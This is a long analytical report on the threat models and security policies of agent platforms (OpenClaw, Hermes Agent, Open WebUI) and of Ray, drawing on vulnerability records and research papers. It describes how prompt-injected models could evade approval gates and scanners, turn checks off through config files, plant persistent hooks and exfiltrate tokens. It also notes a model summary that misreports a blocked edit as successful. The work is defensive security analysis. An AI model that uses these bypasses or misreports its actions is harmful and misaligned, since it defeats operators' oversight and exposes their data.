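| Channel input | Adapters check whether a chat message comes from an approved sender | 119 | 25.3% |
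| Command policy | The software compares shell commands with a list of permitted ones | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | The software turns the model's requests into file, browser and command operations | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Docker confines commands | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | The software installs and loads extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | The software assembles the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
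| Three other layers | The host system, the model provider and other agents exchange data with the platform | 6 | 1.3% |

Suwansathit and colleagues do not count how many advisories describe the failure of a check that the maintainers claimed to enforce. A rough estimate is the 356 advisories, about three-quarters of the total, in the layers that mainly authenticate, authorise or confine (gateway connections, channel input, command policy and the container boundary). But not every flaw in those layers is a failed check. In the smaller February set, 12 of the 35 channel advisories concerned leaked credentials or injected content. The estimate also leaves out some failed checks in tool dispatch. The paper therefore supports the claim that OpenClaw's enforcement often failed, but not a precise percentage.

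Under their threat model, the maintainers close reports of prompt injection that bypasses no check, so such attacks seldom become advisories and enter the sample. The 2.3% for the model's context is therefore weak evidence that Ana faces little risk from prompt injection.

Many of the flaws came from assumptions the developers had not written down. For example, OpenClaw's adapter for the messaging service Telegram let operators approve senders by username, but Telegram users can give up a username, and somebody else can then claim it. If Ana had approved `@supplier` and the supplier later dropped that name, its next owner could have given her agent instructions. The developers had an automated test confirming that approval by username worked. Adapters for several other services, including Discord, Matrix and Google Chat, had similar flaws because each adapter's author had decided separately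 how to identify a sender.

The command policy relied on software being able to tell what a command does from its text. OpenClaw prohibited the `--compress-program` option of the sorting program `sort`, which makes `sort` run another program. But it allowed `--compress-prog`, which `sort` accepts as an abbreviation of the same option.

Suwansathit and colleagues also show how flaws in separate layers could combine. A misled model could call a tool with a gateway address chosen by the attacker, and OpenClaw would connect there and send its token. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway as an operator and make a permitted request that added programs to the list of approved commands. The agent would run those programs on the host. Ana could have followed every instruction in the documentation and still lost her token in the first step. An attacker elsewhere could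 have used it most easily if her gateway was reachable, so following the rule on exposure would have helped even when the software's own checks failed.

### What operators and developers reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) looked at the problem from the users' side. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related forums on Reddit, published between January and July 2026. Two language models flagged posts that might concern security, and the researchers read the 1,218 that both had flagged and kept 162. From OpenClaw's GitHub repository, they took 358 issues with a security label and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern.

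Two annotators coded each report with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 521 instances of 59 types. Access control accounted for 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data for 18.4%, injection for 16.7% and unsafe execution for 11.7%. The paper explains these weaknesses through six mechanisms:

- Outside content, such as an email or web page, shapes the model's behaviour instead of remaining data.
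- The model uses tools with broader privileges than the request needs.
- Secrets enter the agent's persistent context and come out in replies or logs.
- Third-party skills and plugins become part of the trusted environment.
- An agent that is always on repeats a mistake while nobody watches. One user reported a retry loop that consumed about two million tokens in six hours.
- Missing logs and weak approval steps leave people unable to establish what the agent did, or why.

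The first four follow closely from the single trust domain that Pirch and colleagues described. In most of these cases, no operator had to disobey an instruction. For example, asking an agent to debug a project may lead it to read a password file, because reading project files is part of the task.

The percentages are shares of coded weaknesses and do not measure how often operators suffer these failures. One post may contribute several weaknesses, and operators whose agents work well have little reason to post. Some posts pass on news, such as one quoted in the paper that mentions more than 900 exposed gateways, evidently not all the writer's own. The researchers did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable. They also warn that public posts may overrepresent visible failures and leave out company deployments and unnoticed attacks.

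The study reports its counts as lower bounds, and the true number of relevant posts could be much higher. A check of 200 posts that both models had rejected found no relevant ones, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. Across some 20,000 rejected posts, that would mean up to 300 missed reports, nearly twice the number the study found.

### Ray: the same dispute two years earlier

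Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work, much of it machine learning, across a cluster of machines. Anyscale, a company founded by Ray's creators, leads its development. Ray is not an agent platform, but it raises the same difficulty for threat modeling because its purpose is to carry out commands. Users submit a program as a job, and the cluster runs it.

Ray's documentation told operators to run clusters in a safe network, to run only trusted code, and to enforce isolation outside Ray. It warned that anyone who could reach the dashboard or job interface could execute arbitrary code. Unlike the broad exclusions in OpenClaw's February policy, this warning named the interfaces and the consequence.

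In November 2023 the same behaviour entered the CVE catalogue as CVE-2023-48022. According to the record, a remote attacker can run arbitrary code through the job submission interface of Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. The US National Vulnerability Database rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The record also includes the developer's objection that the report is irrelevant because, according to the documentation, Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network.

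Researchers had reported five vulnerabilities at about the same time. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of authentication. In its public response, the company called this a long-standing design decision based on where Ray's security boundary lay, and said organisations should not rely on controls inside Ray to isolate a cluster. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

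In March 2024 the security company Oligo described an attack campaign that it named ShadowRay and traced back to September 2023, before the CVE record existed. Oligo found thousands of exposed Ray servers. On the servers they broke into, attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and found database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for other services. They could get in by sending a request to the job interface, without a stolen token or a malicious link.

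Oligo also argued that the dispute had made the problem harder to detect. Some scanning tools did not report a disputed CVE, so security teams could run an exposed cluster without a warning. Anyscale responded to the campaign by releasing a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are reachable from the internet.

In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used compromised clusters to attack others. It put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000. Like the figures from the OpenClaw scans, this is a count of reachable machines, not victims. Ray 2.52, released at about the same time, added token authentication two years after Anyscale had promised it, but left it off by default.

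### Disobedient operators or unsafe defaults

One can blame the operators in both cases. Ray gave a specific warning, and OpenClaw kept the gateway local by default and documented a safer route for remote access. Developers cannot reverse an administrator's decision to expose a service against such advice, and *ASTELD* lists explicit choice among the causes.

Anyscale's argument also has more merit than the later attacks might suggest. Ray is built to run submitted programs, so running them is not in itself a bug, and a token does not contain a malicious user who has one. Authentication is therefore insufficient, but the ShadowRay attackers were strangers on the internet, and requiring a token would have kept out anyone who did not have one.

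The opposing view is that developers are responsible for a deployment they forbid in writing if their software makes it easy and gives no warning. Cruz calls it "remarkably easy" to expose OpenClaw, and Constantinescu reports SecurityScorecard's complaint about defaults chosen for convenience. Akhond and colleagues argue that layered defences should be built into the agent rather than left to users. They extracted 543 pieces of security advice from Reddit comments, including least privilege (27%) and isolation (17%), and take the repetition as a sign that users often have to make up for missing safeguards. The advice also suggests that some operators know what to do, although the comments do not show how many do it.

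The second view fits Ray better than it fits exposure in OpenClaw. A single network change gave anyone control of a Ray cluster, whereas a stranger who finds an OpenClaw gateway usually still needs a token. The second view does fit OpenClaw's default of running commands on the host without a prompt.

Safe defaults have drawbacks. Mandatory authentication would break scripts that submit jobs without a token, and a sandbox keeps an agent from files it may need. Operators who find a protection too inconvenient will switch it off, but they will at least have made a decision, unlike operators who never knew about the setting. Where developers know that many operators violate an assumption, and the software could easily detect the violation, a sentence in the documentation is a weak substitute for a check. The sentence determines how maintainers will answer a bug report, but it does little for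 operators who never read it.

### Which assumptions the software can check

OpenClaw's developers have turned some assumptions into checks. The software used to pass sandbox settings straight to Docker, on the assumption that they came from a trusted operator. A harmful setting could give the container control of Docker, and through it the whole machine. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a 208-line module added to fix this, which blocks the container from accessing sensitive locations such as `/etc` and Docker's control socket. It also blocks access to parent folders that would expose the socket indirectly.

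For Telegram, the developers stopped accepting usernames and added a repair to the command `openclaw doctor --fix`. The repair looks up the Telegram account behind each approved username and saves its permanent number instead. This spares operators from rewriting their lists by hand, but if a stranger had already taken over a username, the repair would presumably save the stranger's number rather than that of the person the operator meant to approve.

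Software can check part of most assumptions about an agent platform, but developers can only state the rest. The checks below are examples, and some go beyond what OpenClaw does.

| Assumption | What the software can check or enforce | What the developers can only state |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers cannot reach the gateway | It can refuse to listen beyond the local machine without authentication | The network around the machine is trustworthy |
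| Only approved people can give instructions | It can accept permanent account numbers and reject changeable names | The right person still controls the account |
| Only the operator can change the configuration | It can read the folder's permissions | Nobody else knows the operator's password |
| The sandbox confines commands | It can refuse dangerous settings and warn when the sandbox is off | The files the operator shares with it are safe to expose |
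| Installed skills are trustworthy | It can verify that a skill matches the published version | The skill's author is honest |
| People who share a gateway trust each other | It can show who has access | They would accept each other reading their conversations |

Start-up checks can also miss exposure to the internet. Censys mentions that many operators reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that relays outside traffic to a program on a private machine. With such a tunnel, Ana's gateway can listen only on the loopback address, pass every local check, and still answer visitors from the internet if she has put no login in front of it. Detecting this requires a test from outside, like Anyscale's port checker. Operators have to repeat the test after each network change, because a check at installation can't detect a tunnel set up a week later.

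## Hermes Agent: the operating system as the only security boundary

Hermes Agent is an agent platform from Nous Research, a company best known for its openly released language models. It works much like OpenClaw. Its maintainers assume a single trusted operator, as OpenClaw's did before they extended the definition to teams. The main difference is that Hermes Agent's maintainers count fewer of their own safeguards as security boundaries.

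### From the approval prompt to the operating system

The April 2026 version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* promised to protect one operator from the model's actions, but not from other people sharing the installation. It called the approval system, which asks the operator before a dangerous command runs, "a core security boundary". Prompt injection was out of scope unless it got past the approval system, the restrictions on tools or the container. If hidden text on the supplier's page had made Ana's agent delete a folder without asking her first, she could have reported it as a vulnerability.

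The maintainers withdrew that promise in a later version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*. They wrote that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system" and that nothing inside the agent's own process counts as containment. Under this version, the missed deletion is an ordinary bug that anyone can report publicly and that gets no advisory. This version is in an undated copy of the project, whose user guide lists seven security layers. The official guide now lists eight, so the maintainers may have revised the policy again.

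The maintainers also make firmer promises about network access and sandboxes. An adapter that exposes Hermes to a network must refuse all work until the operator has listed the allowed callers, and the maintainers treat any code that lets callers in without a list as a vulnerability. They also treat a sandbox escape as a vulnerability if the sandbox was said to confine what escaped.

Under the new policy, an operator who runs commands on the host while the agent takes in untrusted content is "outside the supported security posture". But commands run on the host by default, and any agent that reads web pages or email takes in untrusted content. So a default installation doing everyday work has no supported protection against a steered model. Ana would be in this position, and she would only find out by reading to the end of the passage on isolation.

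### Input surfaces, the trust envelope and stances

Nous Research defines an input surface as any channel through which content enters the agent's context. These channels include Ana's typing, web pages, emails, files and the results of other tools.

The trust envelope is the set of resources an operator implicitly grants to the agent by running it, typically everything the operator's account can reach. Ana's private keys are in the envelope unless she runs the agent under another account or confines it. The maintainers also use the trust envelope to decide some bug reports. As with OpenClaw, anyone who can change the operator's configuration already counts as trusted, so the maintainers reject reports of attacks that need this access.

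A stance is an explicit statement about how a layer that receives the agent's output, such as the dashboard, a chat adapter or the shell, should treat that output. For example, the dashboard should display it as inert HTML. If an attacker gets the model to include a script in its reply and the dashboard runs the script, the maintainers would accept a report, even though the attack began with prompt injection, because the dashboard broke its stance.

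This makes a stance a claimed property. The same part of the policy covers code that defies "reasonable operator expectations", which is much less precise. The policy provides no way to settle disagreements about whether an expectation is reasonable.

### What the checks inside the agent catch

According to the official Hermes user guide, the approval gate compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion or a download piped straight into a shell. By default, a second language model assesses the matches. It approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and refers the rest to the operator. If nobody answers within five minutes, Hermes refuses the command. The gate could save Ana's files if the agent mistook her price lists for temporary files and tried to delete them.

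Like OpenClaw's command policy, the gate checks a command's text against a list of patterns, so a steered model can avoid them by putting the deletion in a script with a harmless name. The maintainers accept that no such list can be complete, because the shell is Turing-complete.

The model can also avoid the shell by writing Python and running it with a tool called `execute_code`. File operations inside that Python never reach the pattern check. When a request comes through a chat app, Hermes prompts the operator to approve the whole script. But if Ana types her request in a local session and is there to answer prompts, the script starts without asking for her approval. Hermes attributes the turn to her, although the supplier's page may have influenced the script by then.

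The model seems able to change even the gate's settings. They are in `config.yaml`, which the guide lists among the files the file tools can still write, and changes take effect immediately. A steered model could presumably turn the gate off, though a short blocklist of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, would still apply.

Other checks have similar gaps:

| Check | Mistake it catches | How harm can still happen |
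|---|---|---|
| Output redaction removes text that looks like a secret from the display | The model quotes a token in a chat reply | The model encodes the token, or sends it out with a command |
| Credential filtering removes keys and tokens from the environment of commands and MCP servers | A command prints its whole environment into a log | A command on the host reads the file that holds the credentials |
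| Write protection keeps the file tools out of places such as `~/.ssh` | The model edits the wrong file | The model overwrites the same file from the shell |
| Skills Guard scans a skill for suspicious patterns before installation | The operator nearly installs a skill with a familiar attack phrase | The skill's own code does the damage in a form the scanner doesn't recognise |
| A scanner blocks project instruction files that resemble prompt injection | The agent opens a repository with an obvious attack in it | The attacker rewords the text or puts it on a web page |

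These checks are still worth having because a model can do harm without an attacker. Nous Research lists hallucination and training artefacts alongside injected text as causes of unexpected output. The guide gives two examples of such harm. An agent that restarts its own gateway can kill the tool it is using and end up in a restart loop, so Hermes always blocks those commands from inside the gateway. When Hermes blocks a file change, the model's summary may still describe the edit as successful, so the guide tells operators to trust an automatic check over the summary.

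### What stays within reach in each setup

The policy describes two ways to isolate Hermes at the operating-system level. An operator can isolate only the terminal, so that shell commands and file tools run in a container or on another machine. Or the operator can sandbox the entire agent, using Hermes's own Docker image or NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox software.

| Setup | Files | Networks | Credentials |
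|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the host (the default) | Everything the operator's account can reach | Everything the host can reach, including services on the machine itself | Any that the account can read |
| Terminal in a Docker container | The container and any folders shared with it | Open, unless the operator restricts it: the Docker flags in the guide limit privileges and processes, not connections | Those the operator forwards or a loaded skill declares |
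| Terminal on a remote machine | Those of the remote account | Whatever the remote machine can reach | Those stored there, and any that the operator or a skill forwards |
| Whole agent in a sandbox | Folders the operator shares | Whatever the operator's network policy allows | Those the operator supplies for the agent's work |

When the operator isolates only the terminal, the limits in the table apply only to shell commands and the file tools. The code-execution tool, MCP servers, plugins, hooks and skills still run on the host with everything in the first row.

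Suppose Ana moves the terminal into Docker, and the supplier's page contains instructions for the model to find her private key. The model tries a shell command and finds nothing, because the container has no copy of the key. It then tries the code-execution tool, which runs as a process on her laptop and can open the file. The maintainers would close a report of this, because they never claimed that the setup Ana chose would confine that tool.

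Moving the terminal into a container also turns off the approval prompts because, according to the guide, destructive commands in a container can't harm the host. This is true of files the container can't access. But if Ana shares the folder with the price list so that the agent can update it, a mistaken deletion inside the container destroys the real files without a prompt. She can write her own deny rules, which Hermes also applies in containers, but they have the same gaps as any other check on command text. Hermes keeps the prompts when the terminal runs on a remote machine over SSH.

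### Where the user guide contradicts the policy

The guide's introduction describes the guide as covering "every security boundary" and lists command approval as one of them. The April copy has the same sentence, which agreed with the policy at the time. The maintainers have since rewritten the policy, but the introduction on the official site still has the old wording.

Further down, the guide is closer to the policy. It calls write protection "not a hard boundary", and for containment it recommends operating-system permissions and an isolated backend over deny rules. The more serious conflict is over production, where the guide recommends the Docker terminal for a gateway and a terminal on a separate machine for "maximum security". Under the policy, the supported choice is to sandbox the whole agent in production, in shared deployments, and whenever the agent reads content the operator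 doesn't control.

The maintainers would say that approval prompts don't contain a misled model on the host and that a Docker terminal isn't enough for a team's chat bot, but an operator who read only the guide could reasonably conclude the opposite. An operator who read only the policy would choose the right isolation but miss important details, such as the lack of approval prompts in containers.

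She would also miss the hooks folder. When the gateway starts, it loads every valid program in `~/.hermes/hooks/` without asking, and write protection doesn't cover the folder. A steered model on the host could leave a program there that runs at every start. The guide's justification is that anyone with write access to the Hermes folder can already run code as the operator. That argument is sound but incomplete, because this design lets the effects of one successful injection outlast the conversation in which it happened.

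The contradiction could also complicate bug reports. The maintainers accept reports of code that behaves contrary to Hermes's documentation, but reject reports about bypassing the approval gate. A researcher who got past the gate could quote the guide's introduction to argue that the bypass contradicts the documentation. The explicit exclusion would probably prevail, but correcting one sentence in the guide would avoid the argument.

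### The case for isolation beneath the agent, and its limit

Pirch and colleagues argue for this kind of policy by comparing an agent to an operating system. The model is an untrusted user, the tools are the system calls that user can make, and the agent's runtime is the kernel, the core of the system that controls access to everything else. Operating system designers expect users to fall for phishing and run malicious programs, and the system has to enforce its rules anyway. Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's protections should likewise hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

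File permissions pass this test. Hermes's approval gate fails it, because it depends on the attacker writing something recognisable.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents other than Hermes, so their evidence is indirect. They found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, and that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses. They also explain that some projects wrap an existing agent in a secure runtime because adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone. The same reasoning supports Nous Research's preference for sandboxing the whole agent.

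But Pirch and colleagues argue that isolating the agent is not enough and that each skill should have only the permissions it needs, so that a weather skill cannot read private email. A sandbox around Hermes sets the same outer limits for everything inside it, and plugins run with the agent's full privileges. Nous Research recommends that operators who need to separate callers run several instances. Separate instances are easy to reason about, but if Ana wanted to keep web reading away from her company's repository, she would have to run two agents and control what passes between them.

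No sandbox can stop an agent from misusing a credential it is supposed to use. Suppose Ana runs all of Hermes inside OpenShell, shares only the price-list folder, and allows connections only to the model provider, the supplier and GitHub. The agent can no longer reach her private key. OpenShell also keeps the GitHub token off the sandbox's filesystem, which makes the token harder to steal. But a steered model can still trigger an upload of false prices. The sandbox lets the request through because it goes to a permitted address with a valid token.

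The risk is greater with only a Docker terminal. The guide warns that code in the container can read any token the operator forwards and send it elsewhere. In either setup, Ana has to limit what the token permits, for example by restricting it to one repository where a colleague reviews each change. A threat model should therefore record what each credential permits as well as where it is stored.

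### Which vulnerability reports crossed a claimed boundary

stack.watch's *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent*, a page that collects public vulnerability records, lists 41 for 2026, the latest dated 21 October. Many of them note that the maintainers did not respond, so a record does not show that Nous Research accepted the report. But the later policy is specific enough to sort most of them.

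NVD's *CVE-2026-53869 Detail* (2026) describes the clearest crossing, an attack called DNS rebinding. Ana visits a hostile website, and the attacker then changes the site's domain name to point to Ana's machine. Her browser still treats the domain as the website, but its requests now go to Hermes. The wrong domain name in a request reveals the attack, and Hermes did check for it in ordinary web requests. Before version 0.16.0, it did not check WebSocket connections, which stay open for two-way traffic. The attacker's page could therefore send commands and read terminal output without Ana's approval, even if Hermes accepted connections only from her own machine.

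The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-53870* (2026) also crosses a boundary. Before the same release, Hermes stored conversation history and secrets for verifying automated messages from other services in files that every user of the machine could read. In April the maintainers had told operators to separate users through the operating system. Hermes's file permissions undid that separation even when an operator followed the advice and gave each person an account.

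*CVE-2026-14627* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, concerns the check on who may use Hermes through Discord. If the report is right, a caller outside the approved list could get in, which the policy plainly covers. The policy probably also covers a flaw in the bundled catalogue of MCP servers. According to stack.watch, an entry pointed to a branch of a third party's repository that could change at any time, so an operator could review harmless code and later install different code.

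Several reports concern checks that Nous Research has disclaimed. NVD's *CVE-2026-9367 Detail* covers the approval gate's command detector, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026) Skills Guard, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9366* (2026) the scanner for project files. A working bypass of the approval gate counted as crossing a boundary under the April policy, but no longer does under the rewritten one. The severity scores don't reflect these distinctions. All three flaws score 7.3 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard scale, while the Discord flaw scores 5.6.

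INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7113* (2026) describes how a setting named `_INSECURE_NO_AUTH` leaves the endpoint for automated messages without authentication. If the operator has to choose that setting, the case falls under the maintainers' exclusion for switches that deliberately remove protection.

Two cases are harder to decide. In OSV's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* (2026), a malicious repository includes a configuration file that specifies a program for git, the version-control tool, to run. When a user opens the repository and sends any message, Hermes refreshes git's status, and git runs the program with access to the user's API keys. The maintainers have fixed this, though under the policy they could have argued that they don't promise isolation in the default setup. But the model didn't choose the command, and few operators would expect that opening a folder and sending a message would run an attacker's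 program.

The other is the October report on stack.watch, about webhooks, the addresses at which Hermes receives automated messages. Operators can give each webhook route its own set of tools. Because Hermes misread route names containing a colon, a caller with a valid secret for one route could get the tools of a more privileged one. Under the policy, all authorised callers on an adapter are equally trusted, so this would be acceptable. An operator who had given each route different tools would surely disagree. The maintainers could resolve this by exempting webhook routes from this rule, or by warning operators that the per-route settings are only guardrails.

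## Open WebUI: a published list of accepted risks

Open WebUI is a self-hosted web interface for language models that run on the operator's own hardware or at a commercial provider. It also gives the models tools and can run code. Unlike OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, it has user accounts with separate permissions, and its maintainers treat unauthorized access to another user's data as a vulnerability.

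Nous Research tells Hermes operators in general terms which checks it doesn't count as boundaries. Open WebUI's *Known & Accepted Risks* instead lists five specific weaknesses that the maintainers have reduced but do not intend to remove, with a page on each.

### What an entry contains

The maintainers judge each risk against the threat model in Open WebUI's *Security Policy*, last updated on 15 November 2026. They assume that users sign in before reaching any data, that administrators are trusted and share one trust boundary, and that security settings are at their defaults or stricter. They also state that Tools, Functions and Pipelines, the platform's three kinds of extension, run arbitrary code by design.

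Each entry describes the risk, what the maintainers changed to shrink it, why they leave the rest, and how it fits this threat model. A weakness qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

- The maintainers have dealt with the exploitable part, in code or through a setting the operator can apply.
- What remains is not reliably exploitable in practice, or exists only where an operator has deliberately turned a feature on.
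- Removing the rest is technically impossible for the project, costs far more than it gains, or brings no security benefit.

| Risk | What the maintainers did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| First-run admin promotion | The software chooses the first administrator only after saving the account | Two people who register at the same moment may both end up without administrator rights |
| Authentication timing side-channel | Every sign-in attempt does the same slow computation | Very small differences in response time |
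| OAuth token exchange client trust | Operators can list the applications whose tokens they accept | Without the list, the feature accepts tokens issued to any application |
| LLM output unpredictability | Access controls limit what the model can reach | Somebody can talk the model into harmful or false output |
| Agentic application risks | Permissions and isolation limit what an agent can do | Somebody can steer the agent within those limits |

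The first entry shows what "no security benefit" means. The first account on a new installation becomes its administrator. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2730*, two people registering at once through certain sign-in methods could both become administrators, because the user table could still be empty when the software checked it for each of them. Since version 0.9.0, the software has saved every new account with ordinary rights and promoted it only if it is the sole account. If two people register at once, neither may be promoted, which inconveniences the operator but doesn't benefit a stranger.

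### A limit set by the runtime: sign-in timing

When somebody signs in, Open WebUI checks the password with bcrypt, a function made deliberately slow to hinder guessing. It used to run this check only if the account existed. According to Open WebUI's *Authentication Timing Side-Channel*, a sign-in attempt took roughly 150 milliseconds for an existing account and about 5 for a non-existent one. An attacker could submit a list of email addresses, time the responses and learn which ones had accounts. The attacker would still need a password to sign in, but would know which accounts to try common passwords on.

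The software now runs bcrypt against a fixed dummy hash when it finds no user. The maintainers measured response times that differed by a factor of 20 to 40 before the change and about 1.03 afterwards, which they could not distinguish from ordinary variation. Sign-in is also limited to 15 attempts per email address every three minutes, which slows guessing against one account but not an attacker who tries one password on many accounts.

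The remaining timing differences come from the database lookup, the Python interpreter, the processor, the operating system's scheduling and the network. The maintainers can't reduce these to zero from Python. They also considered making every response take a fixed time, but each response would then have to take as long as the slowest legitimate login, and a precise attacker could still observe the work done before the waiting begins. They describe the remaining differences as smaller than a millisecond and not reliably measurable across a network.

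This explains the default setup well. But the maintainers also mention that operators can choose argon2, another password-hashing function. Login attempts on existing accounts with argon2 hashes then take as long as argon2, while attempts on non-existent accounts still take as long as bcrypt, so the times differ again. This difference comes from Open WebUI's choice of dummy hash, not from the processor or the network. The maintainers describe the problem as mitigated and don't warn operators that switching to argon2 may bring it back. They also give no reason for leaving the difference in place and don't tell operators what to do about it.

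She also has to look elsewhere for the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-59218* (2026) lists it as 0.10.0 and rates the original flaw 5.3 out of 10.

### A choice left to the operator: tokens from other applications

OAuth is a standard that lets people use an account with one provider, such as Google, to sign in to other applications. The provider issues an access token to the application, called the client. Open WebUI has an optional endpoint that accepts such a token and opens a session for the person the token identifies. A company can use this endpoint to connect its own portal or command-line program to Open WebUI.

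Suppose Ana's company runs Open WebUI and its administrator, Dora, has turned on this endpoint. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3652* (2026) describes the following attack.

1. The attacker registers an unrelated application with the same provider and gets Ana to sign in to it. The provider issues the attacker's application a token for Ana.
2. The attacker sends that token to Dora's installation.
3. Open WebUI asks the provider about the token. The provider confirms that it is valid and belongs to Ana, but doesn't reveal which application it was for.
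4. Open WebUI finds Ana's account and opens a session for the attacker. If Dora had signed in to the attacker's application instead, the attacker would be an administrator.

The attack works only if the provider identifies Ana the same way to every application, as Google and GitHub do. It got a severity rating of 8.1 out of 10.

Version 0.11.0 added a setting that lists the clients an operator trusts. Once Dora fills in the list, Open WebUI queries the provider to find out which client received the token (a procedure called introspection) and rejects clients that aren't on the list. She has to set the list when she deploys the software, so somebody who takes over an administrator's session can't add to it.

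Open WebUI's *OAuth Token Exchange Client Trust* explains that the maintainers kept the list optional for compatibility, not because of a technical limit. Some companies want to accept tokens from many applications. Google, Microsoft Entra ID, GitHub and Feishu do not support introspection, so no list would work with them. A compulsory check would have locked users out on the day of the upgrade, and operators using one of those four providers would have had no setting to restore access. They might then have stayed on the old version and missed later security fixes.

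Dora gets clear instructions to leave the endpoint off unless she needs it, and to set the list if she turns it on. The advice for the four providers without introspection is less sound. The maintainers tell operators to enable token exchange there only if the list of allowed email domains is an acceptable boundary on its own. But according to the advisory, this list does not constrain the attack, because the victim is a legitimate member of an allowed domain. In the demonstration, Open WebUI refused the attacker's own outside account, then let the attacker in as an employee. The advisory concludes that token exchange has "no safe configuration" with these providers and that operators should leave it disabled.

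An operator who reads only the CVE record may wrongly assume that upgrading fixes the issue. OSV's *CVE-2026-70482* describes it as fixed in 0.11.0, but the advisory warns that upgrading alone is not sufficient. If Dora upgraded and never set the list, her installation would behave as it did before.

### When an agent's mistake counts as a platform flaw

Open WebUI's *Agentic Application Risks* accepts that outside text can steer any agent and commits to limiting the consequences. An agent acting for a user has only that user's permissions. It can run code on the server only if an administrator has configured this. Operators can add filters and confirmation prompts.

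The maintainers decide whether a report describes a vulnerability based on where the defect is, regardless of who triggered it. They close the report if the tool works as they designed it and the agent misuses it, but fix the tool if it does something they didn't intend.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise the supplier's page, and hidden text on the page tells it to delete her file of last year's prices. The agent has a tool for deleting files, which confirms that Ana has permission to delete this one and then deletes it. The maintainers would close a report of this, however much the file was worth, because every permission check worked correctly. They would also treat the lack of a limit on how many files the agent can delete as a matter of configuration. If a researcher tried this on her own account, her report would also fail to meet the policy's requirement that a vulnerability harm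 someone other than the reporter.

Now suppose the page contains a hidden instruction for the agent to read a salary file belonging to Ana's colleague Ben. Ana has no right to see the file, but a built-in tool returns its contents without checking her permissions. The maintainers would accept a report of this flaw, because the hidden text only triggered it and Ana could have exploited it herself by asking for the file.

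OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2721* (2026) records a very similar case. A built-in search tool listed the files in a private collection without checking whether the user could read it. A user who knew the collection's identifier only had to ask the model in a chat message to search there. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3643* (2026) describes another flaw, which let users read the text of other people's files if they knew the file's identifier. The maintainers fixed both. In each case the attacker was a logged-in user rather than a web page, but the missing check would be the same under the test.

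The answer to the second report also depends on who opened the page. If Dora had opened it instead of Ana, her agent would have had an administrator's permissions, and reading Ben's file would have been within its granted privileges. The maintainers would presumably have closed the report, even though Ben would have lost just as much. Administrators therefore have good reason to use an ordinary account when their agents read the web.

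Who wrote the tool also matters. The maintainers apply the test to tools they ship, because they know what those tools should do. For a tool that a user wrote or imported, they do not consider any bypass unintended. Such tools run with the same access as Open WebUI's backend, including access to its database. The statement that an agent cannot exceed its user's privileges can therefore be false for an imported tool whose author forgot a check.

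### How well the permission behind the test holds

By default, only administrators can create Tools. They can let others do so by granting the `workspace.tools` permission, which the maintainers describe as equivalent to shell access to the server. If an operator grants it to someone untrustworthy, the maintainers regard the result as misconfiguration.

People outside the project have accepted this rule. In January 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that publishes vulnerability reports, issued a CVE with a severity of 8.8 because a user with the permission can run Python on the server. According to Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0766* (2026), the maintainers argued that the user was running code that the software had invited them to write, and the Zero Day Initiative withdrew the record in September. The maintainers also said they had made a mistake by originally closing the report without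 a written explanation.

But the argument depends on the permission working. GitHub Security Lab (2026) found that in version 0.6.43 a user could call server tools without permission by naming them in a chat request. An advisory in GitLab's database describes another gap, which let someone who could edit a single tool replace its code and run it without having `workspace.tools`. The reporter specified that the problem was an untrusted user being able to run unconfined code, not tools running such code, which the policy accepts. Because the maintainers had written down what they accepted, the reporter could show exactly which promise hadn't been kept.

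### Whether a project may exclude prompt injection

Open WebUI's maintainers don't count prompt injection on its own as a vulnerability, and neither do OpenClaw's when the attack bypasses no boundary. Open WebUI's *LLM Output Unpredictability* argues, much as David C does, that no patch can make a model's output reliably safe, so the maintainers restrict what the model can reach instead.

Security advisories are useful mainly because operators can learn from them which version to install. No version fixes prompt injection in general. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, anyone could file a new report by rewording an old attack, and every installation would remain vulnerable forever. Operators would then have a harder time finding the advisories they can act on.

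The people who lose data may find this unconvincing, since Ana's file is gone whether the model followed a stranger's instructions or a permission check failed. Others in the security field treat injection alone as a vulnerability. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) describes a chatbot called Millie that users could trick into giving prohibited information, and it mentions no failure of access control. Injection also has a standard weakness class, and GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a flaw in a Salesforce product that has a fixed version. That flaw allowed code injection, however, so Open WebUI's maintainers would probably accept a similar report, but they would probably close one like the Millie report.

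A more serious objection is that the exclusion can hide the developers' own decisions about which tools are on, what an agent may do without asking, and how finely an operator can divide permissions. Open WebUI's policy excludes configuration options and missing features from its definition of a vulnerability, and its maintainers acknowledge that they chose the defaults for ease of setup. Adversa AI's *Open WebUI Agent Security Risks* criticises a default installation for running as root, the account with full privileges, inside its container and for filtering neither input nor output. Adversa AI is a security vendor, and a filter would only be a guardrail. The criticism of the root account is stronger, because a steered agent with a code-running tool gets whatever access the backend has.

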